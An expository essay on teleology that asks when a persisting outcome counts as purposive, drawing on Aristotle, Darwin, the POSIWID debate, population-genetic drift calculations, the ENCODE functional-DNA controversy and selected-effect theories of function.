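# When an Outcome That Persists Counts as Purposive

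## The question, the two senses of purpose, and the cases to be judged

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by its end, as when we say that the heart beats to move blood or that the swallow flies south to escape the cold. People readily explain their own actions and tools this way, because somebody wanted the result. Philosophers and biologists dispute how far such explanations extend beyond these cases. Organs, evolving populations and computer programs trained on data all arrive at outcomes that nobody chose in detail, and some of those outcomes last a long time. An outcome may persist because someone wanted it, because of what it does, or by luck, and it is hard to tell which from the survivors alone. The question is how to distinguish these cases, and whether "purpose" is ever the right word when nobody chose the end.

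An ancient version of the question is whether animals' teeth grow as they do for a purpose. Empedocles, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, supposed that the parts of animals first came together haphazardly, and that the combinations which happened to work survived while others, such as oxen with human faces, perished. Aristotle sets out the case for this view in the second book of his *Physics*. On this view, rain falls because vapour rises and cools, not in order to make corn grow, although the corn grows as a result. Front teeth could likewise come up sharp and molars broad without any purpose, and the animals that happened to be well equipped would be the ones that survived.

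Aristotle replied that teeth come up the same way always or nearly always, and that the results of chance do not. Nobody attributes frequent rain in winter to coincidence, though they might if it fell in summer. He argued that natural things are either coincidences or for an end, and that since their regularity shows they are not coincidences, they must be for an end. The weak step is the assumption that these are the only two options. Winter rain is regular too, and his opponents had just offered rain as an example of something that happens without an end. Regularity is evidence against coincidence, but a ball that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl is regular as well.

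Aristotle had another reply, which holds up better. Empedocles had said that the backbone is divided into vertebrae because the foetus lies twisted in the womb and the bone breaks. In *Parts of Animals*, Aristotle objected that this leaves out the seed, which has formative powers of its own, and the parent, which had a backbone of that kind before the child existed. An account of which animals survive explains nothing about the next generation unless offspring resemble their parents, and Darwin's theory would later need this heredity. It is uncertain how much of this the historical Empedocles would have recognised. Giardina (2016), in *Empedocles and the Other Physiologists in Aristotle's Physics II 8*, argues that Aristotle made Empedocles stand for all the earlier philosophers, whose materialism Aristotle took to imply a mechanical explanation of nature.

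### Subjective, objective and imputed purpose

Aristotle thought it absurd to deny a purpose merely because nobody can be seen deliberating. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he wrote, it would produce ships by nature. His teacher Plato had described a divine craftsman who made the world and its living things after an ideal pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Plato's teleology depends on a mind outside the organism, while for Aristotle the goal of an embryo's development lies within the embryo.

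The two positions correspond roughly to two senses of "purpose". A *subjective purpose* is an end that some agent holds or chooses, whether that agent is a designer, a user or the system itself. An *objective purpose* is an end said to belong to a process, part or outcome as a matter of fact, whatever anyone wants or thinks. An observer can also impute a purpose that fits neither sense. For example, someone may say that a river is trying to reach the sea, though neither the speaker nor the river wants it to get there. The remark may be useful for predicting where the water will go, but it attributes an end that nobody holds and that does not belong to the river.

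Writers use "objective" in two ways. It can mean that the end belongs to the thing described and is not just an observer's interpretation, or that the end exists independently of any mind. If a hungry rat in a maze wants the food, its goal is objective in the first sense but not the second. The rat would have the goal even if no psychologist had ever watched it, but the goal depends on the rat's own mind. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) asks whether statements about the goals of organisms report objective facts, and he would say that they do for a rat with real desires. On the definitions above, the rat has a subjective purpose, and it is an objective fact that the rat has it.

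A thermostat poses the same problem in reverse. Its set temperature is a fact about the device, which would keep the room at 20 degrees even after everyone had forgotten setting it, but it has that setting because somebody turned a dial. An objective purpose must meet the harder standard of belonging to the thing without anyone's wants or beliefs making it so. Philosophers dispute whether the thermostat's set temperature meets that standard.

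Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that people cannot help judging organisms as if ends governed them. Organisms grow, heal and reproduce, and he held that human beings are unable to explain such things as they would explain a machine. For Kant, this reflects the limits of human faculties and gives us no knowledge that nature has ends. His readers still disagree about what biology should do with this view. Some treat the "as if" as a tool for finding mechanisms, to be dropped once the mechanisms are found, while a minority think biology should turn the purposiveness of organisms into a proper scientific concept.

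### Natural selection, and the attempt to replace the word

Kant wrote before natural selection provided a good account of how adapted organisms could arise without a designer. Natural selection is a change in a population caused by heritable differences that affect survival or reproduction. Suppose that a thousand beetles live on dark soil, 900 of them pale and 100 dark, and that young beetles inherit their parents' colour. Birds find the pale ones more easily, so 40 per cent of the pale beetles (360) live to breed, compared with 80 per cent of the dark ones (80). If every survivor leaves the same number of young, about 18 per cent of the next generation is dark, up from 10 per cent. The ratio of dark to pale doubles each generation, so after four generations it has risen from 1:9 to 16:9, and 64 per cent of the beetles are dark. No beetle changed colour, and no bird was trying to change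 the population. Without inheritance, the change would not accumulate, because birds would still eat more of the pale beetles every year, but each new generation would start again at 10 per cent dark.

From the start, people read Darwin's theory both as ending purpose in biology and as restoring it. Before Darwin, the best explanation of adaptation was the one in William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802), that a benevolent Creator had designed living things for certain ends. Darwin explained adaptation without the Creator, and so Michael Ghiselin, a biologist and philosopher, credits him with "getting rid of teleology". But Darwin's theory also explains why a trait is present by what the trait does, as when we say the beetles are dark because dark beetles escape birds. Appeals to final causes always had this form, except that here the effects lie in the past. Theories of "selected effects"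 base an account of function on this kind of explanation. Darwin wrote of "final causes" in his notebooks and kept doing so all his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars now agree that he removed Plato's kind of teleology, which relies on an external designer, but disagree about whether what he left in its place is teleological.

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested a new word, "teleonomy", to avoid the quarrel, though Boris Hennig notes that he did so only in passing. Pittendrigh drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and wanted to name adapted, goal-directed systems without committing himself to Aristotelian final causes. The word would let biologists describe products of evolution, such as a turtle's trek up the beach, as goal-directed without implying that evolution itself was following a plan.

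The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr took up the word and made it stricter. He had listed why colleagues distrusted talk of ends: it seemed to bring in a special life force, let the future cause the present, conflict with mechanical explanation, and put minds where there were none. To meet these objections, he called a process teleonomic only when a program guides it toward an endpoint. The program, chiefly a genetic one, exists before the process begins, so the cause precedes the effect, as in any other physical process. A salmon's return to its native stream and a bacterium's movement toward oxygen both qualify. *Foundational issues of network models in biology* records that he did not extend the term to historical processes such as evolution.

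The weak point of Mayr's version was the program, which Okasha considers a metaphor at best, since the activity of genes depends heavily on surrounding conditions and a genome is not a fixed list of instructions. *Teleonomy in living systems* (2023), an overview for a special journal issue, compares Pittendrigh's original idea to "internal teleology" and regards Mayr's version as an externalist reinterpretation of it. The term "teleonomy" was most popular in the 1960s and 1970s. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace how it then became marginal in evolutionary biology, though interest has recently revived.

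### Saying whose purpose it is

A new word could not settle the matter, partly because people who disagree about purpose are often talking about purposes that belong to different people or things. Anyone judging a case should therefore first say which they mean: a designer's purpose, a user's purpose, the system's own purpose, the function of a part, or the direction of a whole process.

The engineer who designed a thermostat may have wanted something cheap that would pass inspection, while a tenant uses it to keep seedlings alive. The thermostat's own end, if it has one, is the set temperature, and the metal strip inside it is for opening and closing a circuit. Someone might add that heating technology as a whole is moving toward lower energy use, but that is a claim about the direction of a long history, not about this thermostat. All of these claims could be true together, but evidence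 for one is seldom evidence for another. An interview with the engineer would show what the engineer wanted, but not whether the thermostat has any end of its own.

In living things, the function of a behaviour can also differ from its goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the movement follows the light, so Wright called steady light the goal. He thought the function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha doubts the biology and thinks avoiding predators is the more likely benefit, but he agrees that a behaviour's function can be distinct from its goal and merely accompany it. Some things, such as a stag's antlers, have a function but are not the kind of thing that can have a goal.

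Biologists attribute goals in three different settings, which Okasha separates because the claims differ in kind. One is the debate Mayr took part in, about why so many biological processes reliably reach an endpoint. For example, tadpoles become frogs, bodies hold their temperature, and salmon return to their home streams. Mayr and his opponent, the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who tried to identify goal-directedness by a system's organisation and behaviour, both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed. Okasha is less sure that these processes form a single kind. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help anyone understand how a salmon finds its stream, and psychologists have found that from an early age people see intention where there is none. He thinks people are probably projecting goal-directedness onto these processes unless the processes share an internal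 feature, such as a state that represents the endpoint.

Researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for acts that stem from a mental representation of the goal. Their standard example of behaviour that falls outside this definition is an insect flying toward a light, which Mayr would have counted as goal-directed. Okasha concludes that some animals very likely do have goals in this narrower sense, but that other cases of apparent planning rest on simple rules.

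Finally, evolutionary biologists talk about organisms as if they were agents. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she does not want to waste resources on them. This is shorthand for the evolutionary function of the behaviour and implies nothing about what goes on in the rat. Okasha defends this way of talking as useful so long as an organism's traits all serve the same overall end. One of his examples is an ant that does not meet this condition. When it carries a certain liver fluke, it climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This makes no sense as something the ant is trying to achieve, but the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

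Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, held that the purpose of a system is what it does, a well-known slogan now often shortened to POSIWID. He argued that there was no point in crediting a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to reach it on a small diesel train full of noisy tourists and with no smoking carriage. He concluded, half in jest, that the railway existed to discourage him from travelling, and the diesel train to prevent him from working or smoking. Absurd as this was, he thought it supported his view that the observer imputes the purpose. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer will do so from the system's actions. As Beer explained it, the slogan therefore concerned imputed purpose and implied nothing about what anyone at the railway wanted.

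Later users have been less careful. In *Systems*, Anil Dash (2024) advises people to start by assuming that a system's outputs are precisely what it was "designed to do", which turns an observation about behaviour into a claim about a designer. The blogger nelhage (2025) identifies two readings behind many of the arguments about the slogan. The first is advice to engineers that, when debugging, they should check what a subsystem actually does, such as whether it logs a message, and disregard what it is supposed to do. The second treats a persistent harm as evidence that the people in charge secretly intend it. nelhage considers the advice close to a truism, and the inference to motive a rule of thumb that needs support from other evidence.

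Scott Alexander argued against the slogan in April 2025 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure as many people as it can, and the emissions are a side effect of transporting people. Taken literally, the slogan leaves no room for failure or side effects. His follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, adds something closer to a test. If the hospital were offered a cheap and easy way to raise its cure rate, it would eventually adopt it, but its staff would think it mad to bring a rising rate back down to two-thirds. We can therefore predict what the hospital will do next by assuming that it aims to cure as many patients as possible, but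 not by assuming that it aims to cure two-thirds.

Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, answered that individuals have goals, while systems have purposes. An institution's founders, present leaders and staff may want different things, and it is unclear whose wishes would determine its purpose. A bird's wings are for flying, though nobody intended it. Reddy would use the slogan where an organisation's incentives produce the result, as when a civil service rewards caution and so moves slowly, but not where the task is simply hard.

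Alexander seems right about the hospital, and Reddy is right that "whose goals?" often has no tidy answer. Reddy's own proposal is harder to assess. He suggests asking what outcomes a system reliably produces and what would be different without it, but buses reliably produce exhaust, and there would be less of it without them. He does better when he asks what justifies the system's continued existence. New York keeps paying for buses because they carry people, so carrying people, unlike producing exhaust, helps explain why they are still running. Alexander grants that it can make sense to ascribe a purpose to a system that nobody designed and that contains no people. But the slogan doesn't identify which of such a system's effects is its purpose. Without a further test, it amounts to *retrospective description*, which is naming a process's goal only after seeing what state it reached.

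### The cases

This report uses eight cases to try out the tests that philosophers and scientists have proposed. Some of the cases look purposive to almost everyone and some to almost no one, and a good test should explain why.

| Case | What happens | Whose purpose someone might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rocks on a beach | Waves grind the soft stones to sand and the hard ones remain | The rocks' own, or the direction of the sorting |
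| A neutral gene variant | A version of a gene that makes no difference to survival or reproduction spreads through a population | The function of a part |
| A ball in a bowl | The ball comes to rest at the lowest point, wherever it started | The ball's own |
| A thermostat | The room stays near the set temperature | A designer's, a user's, or the device's own |
| Zebra stripes | Zebras go on having stripes, generation after generation | The function of a part |
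| A bacterium swimming toward food | The cell tends to end up where food is more plentiful | The bacterium's own |
| Natural selection | Populations come to consist of organisms that survive and reproduce well | The direction of a whole process |
| A trained neural network | The program does well at its training task, and does other things that nobody specified | Its developers', its users', or the network's own |

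The rocks and the stripes have both lasted while alternatives disappeared, but rocks have no offspring. The neutral variant does get copied, but it spreads by *drift*, a chance change in a population's make-up that isn't caused by differences in fitness. Someone who saw only the final population might mistake the variant for a useful gene. The ball and the thermostat each reach the same end state from many starting points, but Nagel, who thought that many inanimate systems were goal-directed, wanted to exclude the ball.

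A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* is too small to compare the food at its two ends reliably. It swims in a fairly straight line, stops, tumbles into a new direction more or less at random, and sets off again. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food has been rising, so its runs toward food last longer, and over many runs it drifts toward higher concentrations. Whether this counts as seeking food depends on which account of goals one accepts.

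A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the program on examples, scores its outputs, and shifts each number slightly to improve the score. The developers choose the examples and the scoring method but not the individual numbers, and a network can score well in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. The developers' purpose is usually easy to discover by asking them, but their answer does not settle whether the network has a goal of its own or what that goal is.

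## Ruling out persistence by accident

New York would keep running its buses if they stopped giving off exhaust, but not if they stopped carrying people. This is a simple form of the *counterfactual test*, in which we ask whether a thing would still be here without the effect proposed as its purpose. If it would, the effect may be real and even useful, but it probably doesn't explain why the thing has lasted.

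The test includes the word "probably" because an outcome can have a backup cause. Suppose a town maintains an old bridge for its traffic, but a preservation order would keep the bridge standing if the traffic went elsewhere. Anyone using the test therefore has to check whether a second cause would have taken over.

### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

The test is harder to apply when two properties always occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a child's toy, a cylinder divided by discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. It contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. When the toy is shaken, only the small green balls reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there has been *selection of* both small balls and green balls, because those are the balls that got through, but *selection for* smallness only, because the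 balls passed through the holes due to their size and not their colour. A small ball painted red would still reach the bottom, and a large green one would stay at the top.

Sober (2010) draws the same distinction for living things in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. A population undergoes selection for a trait if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and any heart that does one also does the other. To separate the two, an experimenter could stop the pumping but keep the noise, or muffle the noise but keep the pumping, and see how the animal fared. Geneticists do something similar when two genes always occur together. They disable one, then the other, then both.

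Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favoured, because selection has no mind. Yet they accepted that a drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy by trying each alone. Sober replies that the toy has no mind either, and that a claim about "selection for" is a causal claim of the same kind as the one the drinker tests.

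They also objected that what a sieve selects for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest pieces and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober concedes this about the toy, where he had stipulated that the balls that reach the bottom win. But the toy sorts by size rather than colour on either stipulation. He sees no need to stipulate anything in nature, because selection is always for traits that enhance survival and reproduction. This answers the objection that the cause depends on the observer, but it does not make reproduction anybody's goal.

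The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010) argues more generally for scepticism. It argues that every physical difference between organisms has some causal influence, so the investigator picks out one as the trait selected for. But it also acknowledges that some features must matter more than others, and adds that biologists can seldom know which without long studies like Peter and Rosemary Grant's study of Darwin's finches. This is a fair objection about evidence, but if some differences do matter more, there is a fact about which ones do, even if it is hard to discover.

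The answer depends more on the observer when the rival descriptions are closely related. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, discusses frogs that snap at any small dark moving thing, which was often enough a fly where frogs evolved. It is unclear whether snapping was selected for catching flies, for catching food, or for catching whatever raised the frog's fitness. The philosophers Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths thought the test could not decide between such descriptions, because they belong to different levels of explanation. They contrasted this case with the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. A warm, light coat would have spread, but a heavy coat without warmth would not have, so the coat was selected for warmth.

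Artiga doubts that the frog's case is one of different levels. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so the test cannot separate those two properties, but something could be a fly without being edible. Even so, Artiga does not think the test settles what the frog's brain represents. The test works best when one property could occur without the other and an experimenter could separate them in practice.

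### Luck in numbers

A gene variant may also persist even though none of its effects mattered. In a population of 10,000 animals, each carrying two copies of a gene, there are 20,000 copies. Suppose a mutation changes one of them. By chance, some copies leave more descendants than others, and after enough generations every copy in the population will descend from one of the original 20,000. If the mutation makes no difference to survival or reproduction, the mutated copy is as likely as any other to be that one. Its chance of becoming universal (*fixation*) is therefore 1 in 20,000, or 1/(2N) in a population of N animals.

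Now suppose each copy of the new variant raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by 1 per cent, so that s = 0.01. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance of fixation as approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

For this population the numerator is 0.0198 and the denominator is almost 1, which gives a chance of about 2 per cent. That is some 400 times the neutral figure, but the population still loses the useful variant about 98 times out of 100. Most losses happen in the first few generations, when there are so few copies that one family's bad luck can eliminate the variant.

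Once a variant is fixed, every animal carries it, so the two histories look the same. We also can't conclude that a fixed variant is 400 times likelier to be useful than neutral, because that depends on how often each kind of mutation arises. If 1,000 neutral mutations occur for every one with a 1 per cent advantage, drift will fix 0.05 variants on average for every 0.02 that selection helps to fix, so about five in seven of the fixed variants will be there by drift. A feature that every member of a species shares can therefore be there by chance, which undermines Aristotle's argument that teeth are too regular to be a coincidence.

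The two histories do differ in speed. A neutral variant that reaches fixation takes about 4N generations on average, or 40,000 here, while the useful one takes roughly 2,000. Useful variants therefore spend little time coexisting with other versions of the gene. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised a test that relies on this difference and applied it to the gene for an alcohol-digesting enzyme in three species of fruit fly.

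McDonald and Kreitman first sorted the DNA differences they found by whether they change the protein that the gene encodes. Some don't, because most of a protein's building blocks can be encoded in more than one way, and the test treats these silent differences as neutral. They then counted each kind separately among differences that vary within a species and among fixed differences between species.

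| | Varying within a species | Fixed between species |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the protein | 2 | 7 |
| Leaves the protein the same | 42 | 17 |

If the protein-changing differences were neutral too, their ratio to the silent ones should be the same within species as between them, since both kinds passed through the same populations and were equally subject to chance. Within species the ratio is 2 to 42. At that ratio, we would expect fewer than one fixed protein change alongside the 17 silent differences between species, but there are seven. Chance would produce a table this uneven less than once in a hundred times, so selection probably drove several of the seven to fixation. We can't tell from the counts which ones, or what the altered enzyme did better. The same pattern could also arise without any advantage if the flies' ancestors once lived in small populations, where drift could have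 fixed slightly harmful changes that selection would remove from a larger population today.

### How much human DNA is functional?

Selection can also be detected where it prevents change. If a stretch of DNA matters to an organism's survival or reproduction, most mutations in it harm their carriers and disappear, so it changes more slowly than neutral DNA. Biologists call this *purifying selection* and say that such DNA is under constraint. They have disagreed about whether "functional" DNA in the human genome should mean only DNA under constraint or any DNA with biochemical activity.

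The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, is a large project to map biochemical activity along the genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) combined 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types. It counted a segment as functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein, or displayed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. One such event in one cell type was enough, and 80.4 per cent of the genome qualified.

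Most of the total came from the broadest categories. Cells copied 62 per cent of the genome into RNA, largely in and around genes, and 56.1 per cent was packaged by proteins with certain chemical marks. Only 19.4 per cent lay in unusually accessible DNA or at the mapped binding sites of regulatory proteins. On the consortium's strictest measure, which required a recognisable binding motif or a protein's "footprint" on the DNA, the figure was 8.5 per cent. The same paper cited earlier comparisons between species, which estimated that 3 to 8 per cent of the genome was under purifying selection.

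The biologist Dan Graur became the best-known critic of the 80 per cent figure. In *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015) accuse ENCODE of confusing what a piece of DNA does with why it exists. By the same reasoning, they write, when a car hits a pedestrian, the hood's function is to harm the pedestrian and the pedestrian's function is to dent the hood.

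W. Ford Doolittle bases his objection on the weak relation between genome size and an organism's apparent complexity. Some lungfish have genomes many times larger than ours. Doolittle (2013) asks in *Is junk DNA bunk?* what would happen if ENCODE's methods were applied to such a genome. If the number of functional elements were about the same as in humans, most of the lungfish's DNA would look like junk, and it would be odd for ours to be the exception. If the number rose with genome size, the methods would most likely be picking up a lot of activity that does little for the animal, unless lungfish are far more complex than they look or spread the same functions over more DNA.

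Defenders of the high figure questioned how researchers decide that a sequence changes unusually slowly. Researchers compare it with neutral DNA, often old *transposable elements*, which are sequences that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, point out that this assumes those elements are mostly functionless, which is part of what is in dispute. The objection is less damaging because another comparison is available. *Genomic indicators of gene function* cites evidence that much of the genome also resembles sites within genes where no mutation alters the protein. Those sites may not be perfectly neutral, but using them does not require assuming that transposable elements are mostly functionless.

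Another of Graur's arguments has held up less well. Mutations can damage any functional base, so a larger functional share of the genome means more harmful mutations in each child. According to Grens's *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional*, Graur calculated in 2017 that each couple would need to have 15 children on average if 80 per cent of the genome were functional, and he put the upper limit at 25 per cent. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) disputes this method because it compares people with someone who has no harmful mutations, and such a person is unlikely ever to exist. The burden is much smaller when people are compared with the fittest person who might be born, and it probably does little to restrict the functional share.

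ENCODE's scientists qualified their use of the word "functional" but kept their catalogue of active DNA. Kellis and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, treat biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence as complementary, and leave open whether active DNA without signs of constraint is truly functional. *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014), a letter published that year, accepted the distinction between effects that selection has favoured and roles that a sequence merely plays. It added that the catalogue contains both, and that variation in both can influence disease. That is a good reason to map the activity, but it is not evidence that the DNA is there for a purpose, because a mutation in useless DNA can also cause disease by starting a harmful new activity.

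The original paper had looked for selection. In DNA found only in primates, new variants were rarer inside ENCODE's elements than outside them, as expected if selection were removing some of the variants. The consortium concluded that some of these elements were functional in the evolutionary sense and that the rest were probably "neutral", meaning active in cells but with no effect on fitness.

Estimates of constraint vary partly because they cover different stretches of time. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared pairs of mammals at different evolutionary distances, looking for DNA with unusually few insertions and deletions. Closely related species shared more constrained DNA than distant ones, so lineages must gain and lose functional sequence over time. Extrapolating to the present, they estimated that 8.2 per cent of the human genome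 is now constrained, but that only 2.2 per cent has been constrained in both humans and mice since their lineages split.

More recently, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) compared hundreds of mammalian genomes and confidently identified 3.3 per cent of human bases as having changed too rarely for chance to explain. A companion study from the same project, Zoonomia, estimated that at least 10.7 per cent of the human genome is constrained, including bases that can't be confidently identified one by one. About a tenth is therefore the best current estimate, which fits the suggestion by Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, that perhaps 90 per cent of our DNA contributes nothing to fitness that depends on its sequence.

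| Share of the genome | What "functional" means |
|---|---|
| 80.4% (ENCODE) | Some biochemical event occurs there in at least one cell type |
| 8.5% (ENCODE, strictest measure) | A regulatory protein probably binds at that exact spot |
| 8.2% (Rands and colleagues) | Selection now removes changes to the sequence in humans |
| 3.3% (Sullivan and colleagues) | Selection has detectably preserved that particular base across placental mammals |

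Sequence constraint would miss DNA that mattered only as bulk or as a spacer, because only its length would matter. Not all of the remaining DNA is there by luck, either. About half the human genome derives from transposable elements, many of which spread because they were good at getting copied. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes them as products of "selfish DNA", unlikely to serve any role for the organism. Such an element passes the counterfactual test, since it would be less common if it couldn't copy itself. But this copying benefits the element, if it benefits anything, and often harms the animal carrying it.

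### By-products and borrowed uses

Noses hold up glasses, but people had noses long before anyone made glasses. Most accidental uses are harder to recognize. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of inventing a purpose for every trait, and compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome resting on arches leaves these tapering triangular spaces, but the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the mosaics.

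Evolving Thoughts reports that the example was less persuasive in person, because the whole church seemed to exist to display gold mosaics. The two views differ in what the building is compared with. A dome on four arches would have spandrels even if nobody wanted mosaics, but without the wish for splendour there might have been no such dome. In each case, the counterfactual test has an answer only once we specify what else is held fixed.

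In Darwin's biological example, the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals let the head squeeze through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have the gaps too, though they only have to get out of a broken egg. This suggests that the gaps arose from the way skulls grow, rather than to ease birth, and proved useful at birth later. Darwin's comparison takes the place of an experiment that nobody could perform.

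Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word *exaptation* in 1982 for features that acquired a use they did not evolve for, whether they had evolved for another use or for none. Biologists had called some of these "pre-adaptations", a term Gould and Vrba disliked because it suggested that evolution plans ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of feathers, which may have spread first through their role in mating displays, then helped to keep animals warm, and only later served for flight. If so, feathers would have appeared without flight, but a swallow might not have kept its long wing feathers without it. The test can have different results for a trait's origin and its survival, so a claim about the trait's purpose must specify a time.

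Showing that an outcome persists for some reason other than luck is not enough to show that it is purposive. The hard rocks on a beach are still there because of their hardness, not luck, since they would be sand by now if they had been soft. Yet hardly anyone would say that the rocks are hard in order to last. Many philosophers think the missing requirement is a history of selection among things that reproduce.

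## Tracing the history of selection

Unlike a rock, a zebra inherits its features from its parents, so what stripes did for earlier zebras can help explain why zebras have them today. Biologists disagree about what the stripes did. Darwin rejected camouflage because stripes are conspicuous on the open plain. Others have suggested that stripes cool the air around the animal, or that they draw zebras together into herds. The biologist Tim Caro thinks they deter biting flies, such as the tsetse flies that carry sleeping sickness.

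Field and laboratory studies suggest that these flies do avoid striped surfaces. Caro also collected data on where the flies and the zebras' predators had lived in the past, although the studies would nearly have settled the function of stripes if a trait's function were just whatever it does. In *The Strangeness of Functions*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2019) takes this use of historical data as evidence that "What is the function of stripes?" and "Why did stripes evolve?" were the same question for Caro.

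### How an effect can explain its own cause

A zebra must have stripes before they can deter a fly, so deterring flies seems to come too late to explain the stripes. This difficulty doesn't arise when people are involved. In Garson's example, zoos in southern California rescued the California condor from extinction because it is magnificent and a good scavenger. Condors exist today because of those qualities, and the zookeepers' beliefs about the birds came before the rescue.

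Nobody is known to have done the same for the zebra's coat. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that functions require a designer and that nature contains functions, so God exists. Michael Ruse agrees that functions require a designer, but concludes that biologists who speak of functions are engaging in useful make-believe. Carl Hempel had earlier denied that a trait's function explains its presence. He argued that knowing what a trait does gives us no grounds for expecting that trait rather than an alternative, and only seems to because we already know which one occurred.

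The usual solution is to distinguish one zebra's stripes from stripes as a type of trait, as Allen, Bekoff and Lauder do in *Nature's Purposes*. A zebra's stripes can't be caused by their own effects, but the effects of earlier zebras' stripes can be among their causes. Those earlier stripes deterred flies, so the zebras that had them left more young, and the young inherited stripes. Each cause in this sequence comes before its effect. This account also partly answers Hempel, because the alternatives to stripes were plainer coats that existed in the population and did worse.

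### Wright's definition and Boorse's counterexamples

In 1973 Larry Wright made this kind of explanation into a definition. To say that the function of X is Z, he proposed, means that:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The second clause excludes cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, but this is how it gets there, not a result of its being there. Wright's definition mentions neither minds nor natural selection, because he wanted it to cover tools as well as hearts. Twenty years later, in *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged that much of the work since had refined Wright's idea, even where the people doing it resisted that description.

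Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with two counterexamples that satisfy both clauses. In one, a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and it releases gas because it is there. In the other, a man's obesity discourages him from exercising, so he stays obese. Yet releasing gas is not the function of the break, and preventing exercise is not the function of the obesity. Both cases would also pass the counterfactual test. For example, the scientist would have mended the break if it had been harmless.

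### Adding ancestors

Boorse's examples lack a line of ancestors that survived by doing the same thing. Ruth Millikan made ancestors part of the definition in 1984. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of it. An item has the *proper function* F if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F, partly because of properties the present item has inherited from them, and if the present item exists because they did F.

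An item can also derive a function from whatever produced it. A caddis-fly larva makes a case out of stones. The stones have no ancestors of the relevant kind, but the larva's building mechanism does, so the stones get a function from what that mechanism is for. Millikan intends her definition to cover words, customs and screwdrivers as well as organs.

Karen Neander's version applies only to organisms. She defines a part's function as what parts of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part. Inclusive fitness includes an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own offspring.

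In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), Christie, Brusse and colleagues combine these and similar definitions into four conditions. Deterring flies is the function of zebra stripes if:

1. Some ancestral populations contained both striped and unstriped zebras.
2. Stripes made some of the ancestors less likely to get bitten than unstriped zebras were.
3. Because they got fewer bites, some striped ancestors had more offspring than they would have had with plain coats.
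4. Selection for stripes, due to this advantage, has influenced how common stripes are now.

Each condition needs its own evidence. An experiment with a striped surface provides evidence about the second condition. Caro's data on where flies used to live provide evidence about the third, because stripes could not have reduced bites where there were no flies.

An effect that meets these conditions is one cause of the trait's presence, so citing it helps explain the trait. The conditions also exclude lucky benefits. The male superb fairy wren's bright blue plumage attracts both mates and wildlife photographers, but only attracting mates led his ancestors to leave more young.

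Malfunction was a problem for Wright's account, since a heart that cannot pump isn't there because *it* pumps. If a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, then a heart can have the function of pumping even if it has never pumped. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which depends entirely on the past. Whether the heart can actually pump depends on its present condition.

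A trait can also fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, but most never do, even though they may have nothing wrong with them. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the conditions in which a trait's ancestors succeeded. For a sperm, these include the presence of an egg, and most sperm are never in those conditions.

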